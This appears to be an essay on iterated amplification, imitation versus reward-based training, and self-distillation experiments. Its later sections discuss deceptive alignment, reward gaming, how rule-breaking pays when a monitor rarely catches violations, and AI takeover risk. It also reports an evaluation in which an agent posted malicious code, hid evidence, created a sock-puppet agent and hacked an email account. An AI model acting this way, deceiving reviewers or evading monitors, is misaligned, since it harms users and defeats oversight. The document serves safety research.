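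A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, including reading time, and a comparison took about 1.8. The imitator's 20,000 demonstrations therefore took about 2,170 hours, and the RL model's labels took about 1,380. The RL model did better with less labour, even though each comparison provides less than one bit of information and a demonstration may provide thousands. This fits the idea that demonstrations are most useful at the start and that a reward becomes more useful once the model is fairly good.

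On whole books, RL also significantly beat imitation at 175 billion parameters, and beat it by less at 6 billion. However, the RL models had more training data in this comparison. Labellers who had read the books rated over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, and over 15% of them 5 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

The ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. One passage of *Pride and Prejudice* mentions someone asking for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Labellers at higher levels couldn't catch such a mistake, because they had to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. Wu and colleagues think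 letting labellers consult the book might have helped.

Training on the upper levels was difficult. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on all levels. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before, and the team couldn't explain why.

The project also left out the last part of the original proposal. It didn't train a model to go directly from a book to its summary, so every new book still required the whole tree of steps.

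### Learning to skip the steps

Later experiments did train a model to answer without the extra steps, but with no human involved. One from 2024 used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. The researchers had the model answer questions by a slow method, usually several times, and kept the answers on which most attempts agreed, without checking them against known correct answers. They then deleted the intermediate text and trained the same model to give the final answers immediately.

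In one task, the model had to join the last letters of some words. It was right 30.0% of the time when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After training on the answers it gave with rephrasing, chosen by a vote, it was right 98.0% of the time without rephrasing. Much of this gain came from practising the task and from the vote. Training on its direct answers, chosen by the same kind of vote, gave 69.5%, and training on the answers it gave with rephrasing, without a vote, gave 87.5%.

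On a puzzle about coin flips, training raised the model's score for direct answers from 56.1% to 75.7%, nearly matching the 77.2% it got with the slow method of rephrasing the question first. But on school maths problems, where the slow method was to reason step by step, the trained model did poorly when it had to answer immediately. This is probably because rephrasing mainly clarifies the question, whereas a calculation has steps that the model can't do all at once. Imitative amplification faces this obstacle whenever there is no faster way to reach the human's answer.

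*Context distillation* uses a similar loop, but the model gets help from extra information instead of extra time. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving a model extra text, recording what it writes, and training the same model to produce the same output without the extra text.

### Showing the teacher the solution

Zhao and colleagues combined extra information with coached copying. In their method, *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that can also see a reference solution to the problem. The student sees only the problem. The rest works like on-policy distillation from a stronger model, except that the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, not just for the one the student wrote. Training reduces

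$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat{y}|} D\bigl(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^\star, \hat{y}_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\bigr)\right],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y^\star$ the reference solution, $\hat{y}$ the student's attempt, and $D$ a measure of how far the student's probabilities $p_S$ are from the teacher's $p_T$.

The table gives average scores on four mathematics competitions. No model saw a solution during these tests, so any gain lasts without that help.

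| Qwen3 model | Before training | Copying written solutions | RL | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 28.8% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| 4 billion | 48.3% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| 8 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |

The gains are small. Zhao and colleagues also report each method's best score out of many taken during training, which tends to inflate the results for every method. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that one question on a 30-question competition is worth more than three points, so small differences can easily be noise.

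Self-distillation needed far less text from the student than RL. It used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while RL used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. But Robert and Qader point out that this doesn't make each training step faster. In one comparison at an equal budget, a step took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 seconds with RL.

### Does the student learn from the solution?

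Qwen3 can reason at length before it answers, which is called thinking mode, or answer directly. After releasing their paper, Zhao and colleagues discovered that in the first tests they had prompted the teacher, but not the student, in the thinking format. The teacher therefore differed from the student in two ways, and either could have caused the gains.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, separated the effect of the teacher's thinking mode from the effect of the extra information it saw. They always put the teacher in thinking mode, had the student write direct answers during training, and varied only what else the teacher saw. They then tested the student in thinking mode. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 1.8 points when the teacher saw no solution, 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem,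 and 3.1 when it saw a polished solution. The advantage of the polished solution was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six kinds of help.

A larger study, Qiu and Agarwal's *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), supports the same conclusion. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models repeatedly on hard problems and tested them in direct mode on new competitions. Teachers that saw only the problem raised the models' scores by 16 to 23 points, compared with 6 to 11 points for teachers that also saw the solution.

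The solutions helped the teachers solve problems. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times in a row, seeing the solution raised its success rate from 1% to 64%. But when Qiu and Agarwal showed teachers an attempt containing a mistake and asked whether it was correct so far, the teachers noticed the mistake at most about a quarter of the time, even when they could see the solution. A teacher can reach the right answer by following the solution without working out where the student went wrong.

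The teacher reads the student's text as if in thinking mode but doesn't actually think at length, so the gain in direct mode doesn't come from giving the teacher extra time. Qiu and Agarwal suspect that training makes the habits of thinking mode available in direct mode. Some of those habits take time too. Zhang and colleagues found that the students that did best in direct mode also wrote longer answers, and that their lead disappeared when only the first 4,000 tokens counted. To that extent, the students had learned to take more time rather than to do better without it.

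The models also rarely learned to solve hard problems without thinking. Qiu and Agarwal selected problems that their models had failed in all 16 attempts without thinking, then trained the models on each problem about 16 times. Afterward, the models solved these problems in 3% to 7% of attempts without thinking, compared with 62% to 78% in thinking mode. The problem sets were small and provided at most about 30 training updates, so longer training might do more.

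### When self-teaching does harm

Models can also get worse. When Zhang and colleagues had students write long attempts in thinking mode during training, training with the same teacher and solutions lowered their scores instead of raising them. Robert and Qader cite losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length. They describe the main danger as *collapse*, in which the model can produce fewer and fewer ways of reasoning about a problem.

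Qiu and Agarwal found that a modified version of the method avoids much of the damage. It discounts the part of the teacher's advice that comes from the solution alone and stays closer to what the original model would do. When the teacher and student were both in thinking mode, this version ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting score, while the ordinary version ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below it.

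This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn something from solutions. Without the solution, a teacher in the same mode as the student would start out identical to the student, so there would be nothing to learn.

### Information that no student can recover

Some of what a teacher knows can't pass to a student at all. Let $z$ be the teacher's extra information. If $D$ is the forward KL divergence, the best a student can do at a given point is to average over everything the teacher might have known,

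$$p_S(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, p_T(a \mid x, z),$$

where $x$ now includes the text so far. When only the teacher knows which of two boxes holds a prize, for example, the student still opens each box half the time, however long it trains. The loss that remains equals the information that the teacher's choice of token gives about $z$.

A mathematical solution is different in principle, because the problem determines which answers are right, so a student with enough ability could work out what the teacher read. But a student that can't do the calculation may learn to bluff, like a model trained on facts it doesn't know. Robert and Qader similarly warn that a teacher with too much information can lead the student to memorise shortcuts it can't use later.

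Training on explicit corrections had a related problem. Qiu and Agarwal showed teacher models the solution, had them repair wrong attempts, kept only the repairs that made sense on their own, and trained student models to copy them. The students got better at predicting such repairs but no better at making them when they worked alone. The test was small and used problems the models usually solved anyway.

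### How close are these tests to the original proposal?

| Experiment | Amplified teacher | Does a human take part? | Are correct answers used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (Christiano and colleagues) | a program that asks M subquestions | no | only for basic facts |
| Books (Wu and colleagues) | people who read M's summaries | yes | no |
| Skipping steps (2024) | the same model with extra steps | no | no |
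| Self-distillation (Zhao and colleagues) | the same model with the solution | no | yes |

Only the puzzle experiment repeated the loop until M could do much more than at the start. The book experiment was the only one that involved people, and in it, training with a reward based on their preferences did better than imitation.

In self-distillation, it seems to matter less than one would expect whether the teacher sees a correct solution. A correct solution could act as a hidden reward, since it pulls the student towards answers that someone has already checked. But Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, gave teachers solutions by a larger model, some of which ended in a wrong answer, and whether the solution was right made little difference to the student. When students instead copied the solutions directly,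 those that copied wrong ones ended up significantly weaker.

Rewards may still have contributed to this skill earlier, because these Qwen3 models learned to reason from larger models trained with RL. Moving the skill from thinking mode to direct mode therefore doesn't show that a model could have learned it by imitating people.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

All these experiments measured accuracy or quality, but the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that a large system built from trustworthy copies of a person might not be trustworthy itself.

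Yudkowsky imagines many people who each work for one day on a small piece of a problem and never see the whole. Together they might carry out a computation that none of them understands, as clerks following a rulebook could run a computer program. Their good intentions would then have no effect on what the computation does. Yudkowsky asks how people who can learn only algebra in one day could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, except by blindly running some other intelligence.

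Christiano replied that harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores well on some goal. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still start a harmful search by accident, and that the plan would fail if they couldn't become more capable without one. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

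Yudkowsky also doubts that a system can keep improving when nothing outside it measures success. A Go network might play better the longer it runs, but if its judgement stops improving at some point, copying its later conclusions can't make it play any better. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than a human with unlimited time to think, but he believes people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

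The most serious objection to imitative amplification is that the copies may be imperfect. The proposal's main attraction is that an exact copy of a good person would be as safe as that person, which Yudkowsky grants. But imitating a person exactly may be harder than outperforming them. For example, beating a Go master is easier than imitating one so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference.

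An inexact copy may be less safe than the original, depending on how the two differ. A copy that is just like a good person but slightly less clever would probably be fine, but one that merely seems human to human judges could have any flaw those judges can't detect. As in driving, a low average error can hide rare but dangerous behaviour. A large tree of copies also involves far more questions than a single copy would, so a rare fault has more chances to appear.

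Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he called perfect imitation implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He proposed having a smarter overseer examine how the weaker model reached its answers, and searching for the situations where the model is most likely to behave badly. He considered both hard.

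## What can replace imitation where it is too weak, and what does that cost in safety?

The closest alternative to imitative amplification is approval-based amplification, in which M learns to produce answers that Amp(M) rates highly. Christiano came to prefer it, but Hubinger thinks it gives up the main attraction of imitation, which is that we know what perfect training would produce.

### Where perfect training would lead

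Hubinger calls a training objective *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that does as well as possible on it is at least trying to do what we want. If $L$ is the loss, this is a condition on every model in the set

$$\mathcal{M}^\star = \arg\min_{M} L(M).$$

The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes, which HCH would still make.

No real model reaches the optimum, but the optimum affects what happens as training gets stronger. Suppose a developer trains a model to write reports on transit designs and rewards the reports that readers find convincing. While the model is weak, its most convincing reports are probably its soundest. A stronger model may find ways to convince readers without being right, and further training then makes the reports worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it hard. With imitative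 amplification, stronger training should bring M closer to HCH. Hubinger concedes that M could still go wrong on the way there, for instance by behaving well only during training.

Approval-based amplification has a different end point, which Hubinger finds by tracing the training backwards. The final model maximises the approval of a human who consults an earlier model, which was itself trained to maximise the approval of a human consulting a still earlier one, and so on. The tree contains an approval-seeking model at every level, so nobody can predict what these models would do just by thinking about people. To restore HCH as the end point, the human could write an answer before seeing M's, then rate how close M came. Hubinger doubts this would work, because seeing M's answer could still sway the rating.

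A technical objection to the definition is that a model could give exactly HCH's answers and also break into the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the answers, this model does as well as any other, so no such objective meets the definition. Hubinger responds by counting every way the model can affect the world as part of its output. That repairs the definition, but an ordinary imitation loss compares only the text, so it would not penalize the break-in.

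### Would HCH be safe, and would it be any use?

Hubinger thinks there is a strong case that a tree of people is safe if its designers can instruct the people not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs by hand, which was Yudkowsky's worry. A critic replied that human society is also made of people but often does things no intelligent individual would choose.

A misleading argument or a threat could corrupt one person in the tree, who then passes it on to others. The designers could make this harder by letting each person see only a little text at a time, but Hubinger doubts that people could do much under that limit.

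Instructions involve the same trade-off. If the designers tell everyone in HCH to answer only simple arithmetic questions, it is safe but useless. Claiming that HCH is safe therefore means little without also specifying how capable it would be. Hubinger thinks a carefully instructed HCH is more likely to be too weak than dangerous. Yudkowsky's general complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* was similar. Christiano could answer each objection separately, but Yudkowsky saw no single version of the scheme in which all the answers held at once.

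### The case that copying people is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a broader argument for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, without mentioning amplification. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how that training fails.

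David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, offers such an explanation. People plan, so a good imitator of human decisions should learn something like human planning, but it probably won't learn it exactly. The human might plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, while the imitator learns a version without those limits. For example, it might model a shopkeeper who orders stock for the coming season as someone maximising profit over all time. Unlike the shopkeeper, a capable planner with that goal could have reasons to gather power. Krueger is quite uncertain about this. The errors might be harmless, and developers might be able to restrict the imitator to models that don't plan.

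Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to account for all its data. A planner without limits would try to gain control of resources wherever that helped, and no person in the recordings behaves that way. A model that was human in most situations and a perfect optimiser in a few would be needlessly complicated. This is a good answer to the extreme version of Krueger's worry, but it is less convincing about a planner with human-like methods and a slightly wrong goal, which could match the recordings closely. Such an error may do little harm in a machine as capable as one person, but it may do more if the machine keeps getting stronger.

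Another worry is *deceptive alignment*. Part of the network might develop its own goal, imitate people well during training to avoid being changed, and pursue the goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. That part would need to believe that its outputs affect its future training and later the outside world, but predicting people doesn't require these beliefs. It could also predict equally well with a simpler model of the world, in which the world ends when the current computation does.

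Their other reason is that the deceptive part would do nothing useful during training. Some other part of the network must already be computing what a human would do, and the deceptive part only has to approve the result. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should gradually repurpose those parameters. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built and is harder to make when the two parts share parameters.

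They also discuss a model that starts writing a story about a machine taking over the world and then acts it out. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a model that copies them would produce a fictional plot rather than a workable plan.

That reply relies on human limits, which imitative amplification is designed to overcome. After several rounds, M copies a human with a great deal of help, and this teacher may be able to make plans that no unaided person could. No human has ever taken control, but that is little evidence about such a teacher. We have no record of what even an ordinary person would do with the power to dominate everyone else. Cohen and Hutter's case is therefore strongest for a model that copies unaided people, while the safety of later rounds again depends on whether HCH is safe. Their conclusion also covers only extinction. A perfect imitator of people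 would sometimes lie and commit fraud, as people do.

### Why Christiano moved towards ratings

A passenger can often tell that a bus timetable is bad without being able to write a better one. If judging is generally easier than producing, a human can teach M more by rating its answers than by writing answers for it to copy. M might also come up with a good idea that no human would have had but that a human could recognise as good. Hubinger accepts both points but adds that some ideas are convincing and wrong. If the faults in such ideas take years to show, approval-based training will at first seem to work better than it does.

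Christiano was more concerned about the gap in ability between teacher and learner. Even when Amp(M) is too capable for M to copy, M can still learn from ratings which of the things it can do is best. The research group Ought, which studied amplification with human participants, also moved toward ratings, partly because experiments with people are easier to run when the participants rate answers.

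Hubinger replies that imitation could also give rich feedback if a powerful language model measured how far M's answer was from the teacher's. Such a measure could give "big" nearly full marks where the teacher wrote "large". It would also be *differentiable*, meaning software could calculate how a small change to each of M's parameters would alter the score, whereas a human rating gives only the score.

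This would answer much of Christiano's complaint that imitation treats all wrong answers alike. But if the measure doesn't penalise harmless differences, an exact copy is no longer its only optimum, so part of the guarantee is lost. M might also learn to exploit mistakes in the measure, as it might with a human rater. The most direct test so far favours ratings. In OpenAI's project on summarising books, training that included comparisons did better than imitation and took less labour.

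### Would an imitator end up seeking approval anyway?

If the two schemes lead to the same place, the choice between them matters much less. William Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that they do. For a question $Y$, let $D$ be the set of possible answers, and let $s(X, Y)$ be the amplified model's reply when asked how good answer $X$ is. The best-rated answer is

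$$X^\star = \arg\max_{X \in D} s(X, Y).$$

In Saunders's version of imitation, the amplified model samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and M learns to produce that answer. In the RL version, M writes its own answers, and training makes each one more likely in proportion to its score. With unlimited computation and perfect training, both versions of M learn to give $X^\star$.

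Wei Dai, a frequent critic of amplification schemes, asked why an imitator would look for $X^\star$, since if the human considers a few answers and stops, perhaps for safety, M should do the same. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said that both of Saunders's procedures were really RL, and that ordinary imitation would train M on the amplified model's answers to many questions. Hubinger agreed with Dai and Shah.

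Saunders replied that nothing in imitative amplification prevents the human from running such a search. Suppose the human asks M for 1,000 transit plans and then asks which is the most convincing. If a brilliant argument conceals a serious flaw in one plan, the search is likely to pick that plan, and M will learn to produce plans like it. The designers could forbid large searches, but they would have to define a safe search and check that the system could still do its job.

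So the schemes differ, but the difference depends on how the human works. A human who runs a search knows what the question is about and can decide how many answers to consider. An RL algorithm keeps searching throughout training and may eventually find an answer that fools the rater. Christiano thought competitive systems would need large searches under either scheme, so their designers would have to make the rater hard to fool in both cases. If he is right, imitation is clearly safer only for problems that people can solve without large searches. Saunders was most optimistic about combining the two methods.

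### Mixing imitation with rewards

Several compromises keep part of the imitative scheme and add a reward where imitation is weak:

| Compromise | Where the reward comes from | Is HCH still the end point? |
|---|---|---|
| Infer what the teacher wants, then train M to achieve it | the teacher's demonstrations | no |
| Train with rewards, but penalise leaving the imitator | any source | not in general |
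| Add a reward to imitation and phase it out | a task that M helps a human do | yes, if the reward disappears |
| Train an imitator of HCH and use it as a judge | the judge's approval | only for the judge |
| Let an imitator plan and train motor skills separately | success at each movement | only for the planner |

Inferring a reward from demonstrations avoids asking a human for approval. It copies what the teacher values, but not how the teacher pursues it. If a mayor's decisions suggest a preference for shorter journeys, M may find ways to shorten them that the mayor would never have thought of. Some would be clever and others appalling, but a perfect imitator would not propose any of them.

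The second compromise is common in language models, such as InstructGPT, which was trained with a penalty for departing from the supervised model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of penalty can fail when the starting model predicts a trusted person's actions, because a predictor that is unsure what the person would do has to give some probability to things the person would never do.

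Suppose a person would never threaten a colleague, but the imitator has seen few similar situations and gives a threat a probability of one in 1,000. For a policy that always makes the threat, the KL divergence from the imitator is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.001} \approx 10 \text{ bits}.$$

A system that does something the person would never do has infinite divergence from the person. But its divergence from the imitator may be only ten bits, which is small over a long answer, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, which formally limits how often the system does something the person wouldn't. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator, so developers would have to approximate it.

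A developer can also add a reward temporarily. In one of Hubinger's proposals, M imitates Amp(M) and also earns a reward when a human who uses its answers does well at some task. The reward could teach M to handle long tasks in which it is hard to tell which step mattered. If the developer then reduces the reward to zero, the end point is HCH again, so M keeps the new skill only if HCH would have had it too. Rewarding M for changing what a human does may also teach it to trick people.

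In a related proposal, the developer trains a separate agent by RL and trains M to help a human predict what the agent will do, then discards the agent and keeps M. This could transfer a skill learned by RL to an imitative system, much as students learned mathematics from RL-trained teachers. But a dangerous agent may do damage before the developer discards it.

A judge that imitates HCH is easier to reason about. It could rate M's answers, or decide which of two models won a debate. But the models it judges still learn to win its approval, so they will benefit from any flaw in it. An imitator is never exact, and training against it is an effective way to find where it differs from HCH.

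The simplest division of labour is in robotics, where an imitative planner could decide that a cup belongs in the dishwasher and skills trained by RL could pick it up and carry it. Each skill's reward arrives within seconds and depends on something easy to check, such as whether the cup is upright. A grasping skill can break a cup or hurt someone, but it has little opportunity to learn how to mislead a supervisor. Developers could also make each skill stop when a situation looks too unlike its training, a safeguard borrowed from Hubinger's discussion of narrow systems. This arrangement doesn't help if imitation is too weak to train the planner.

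### Does weakness at motor control matter?

Hubinger's conjecture gives up fine motor control because he expects the main uses of advanced AI to be cognitive, such as building the next AI system. In 2026 this forecast looks good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano saying that "the process of AI development itself is increasingly automated". That work is almost entirely reading, reasoning and programming. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it. Robots and self-driving cars also have commercial uses, but their developers can train motor skills separately.

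The forecast doesn't imply that imitation can compete, though, because developers also use RL for cognitive work. Even the small models that learned mathematics and programming by imitation mostly copied models trained with RL. A company that tried to automate AI research by imitation alone would compete with companies that also use RL for it. Hubinger was willing to accept a safe method that needs some constant factor more resources than its rivals, such as twice the computation, but that allowance wouldn't cover a method that never reaches their level.

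### Models that learn to game their grading

Christiano helped invent the training of language models on human ratings. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned that this training rewards a model for a high score, not for actually helping people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Field reports that the researchers see this kind of training as a temporary band-aid.

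Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's estimate that if development continues as fast as possible, the chance that AI systems take over within three years is "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can't stop them. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under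 control.

Gaming a reward is an old problem. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described in 2016 how a badly specified reward led an agent to put collecting it above other measures of success. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a more recent set-up, in which an agent earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule pays whenever

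$$g > d\,c,$$

where $g$ is the extra reward it brings, $d$ the chance of being caught and $c$ the penalty. Suppose a forbidden shortcut raises the agent's chance of earning one point from 50% to 90%, so that $g = 0.4$. If the penalty is two points and the monitor catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty is only 0.2, and training favours the shortcut. A monitor that caught more than one in five would remove the incentive, but further training may also make the agent better at avoiding the monitor.

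Baum argues that with a safe method, more training should make a system safer. Hubinger wanted imitation for much the same reason. If a reward replaces imitation, more training may no longer make the system safer.

The GitHub incident alone doesn't show that rewards were to blame. People also invent fake supporters to win arguments, so Claude could have learned the trick by imitating human text. Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a podcast episode with Bronson Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research, offers more direct evidence. It discusses transcripts in which models reason about their graders, deceive safety reviews and show motivated reasoning caused by RL.

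Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that such behaviour will grow into a takeover by default. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the arguments make deceptive AI plausible enough to work on, but that none is strong enough to make him expect it. Developers currently run RL on tasks that last a week at most, so he predicts that models will learn to grab rewards in the short term. On this view, training with rewards is less risky when tasks are short, and the risk could grow as developers use RL to teach longer ones.
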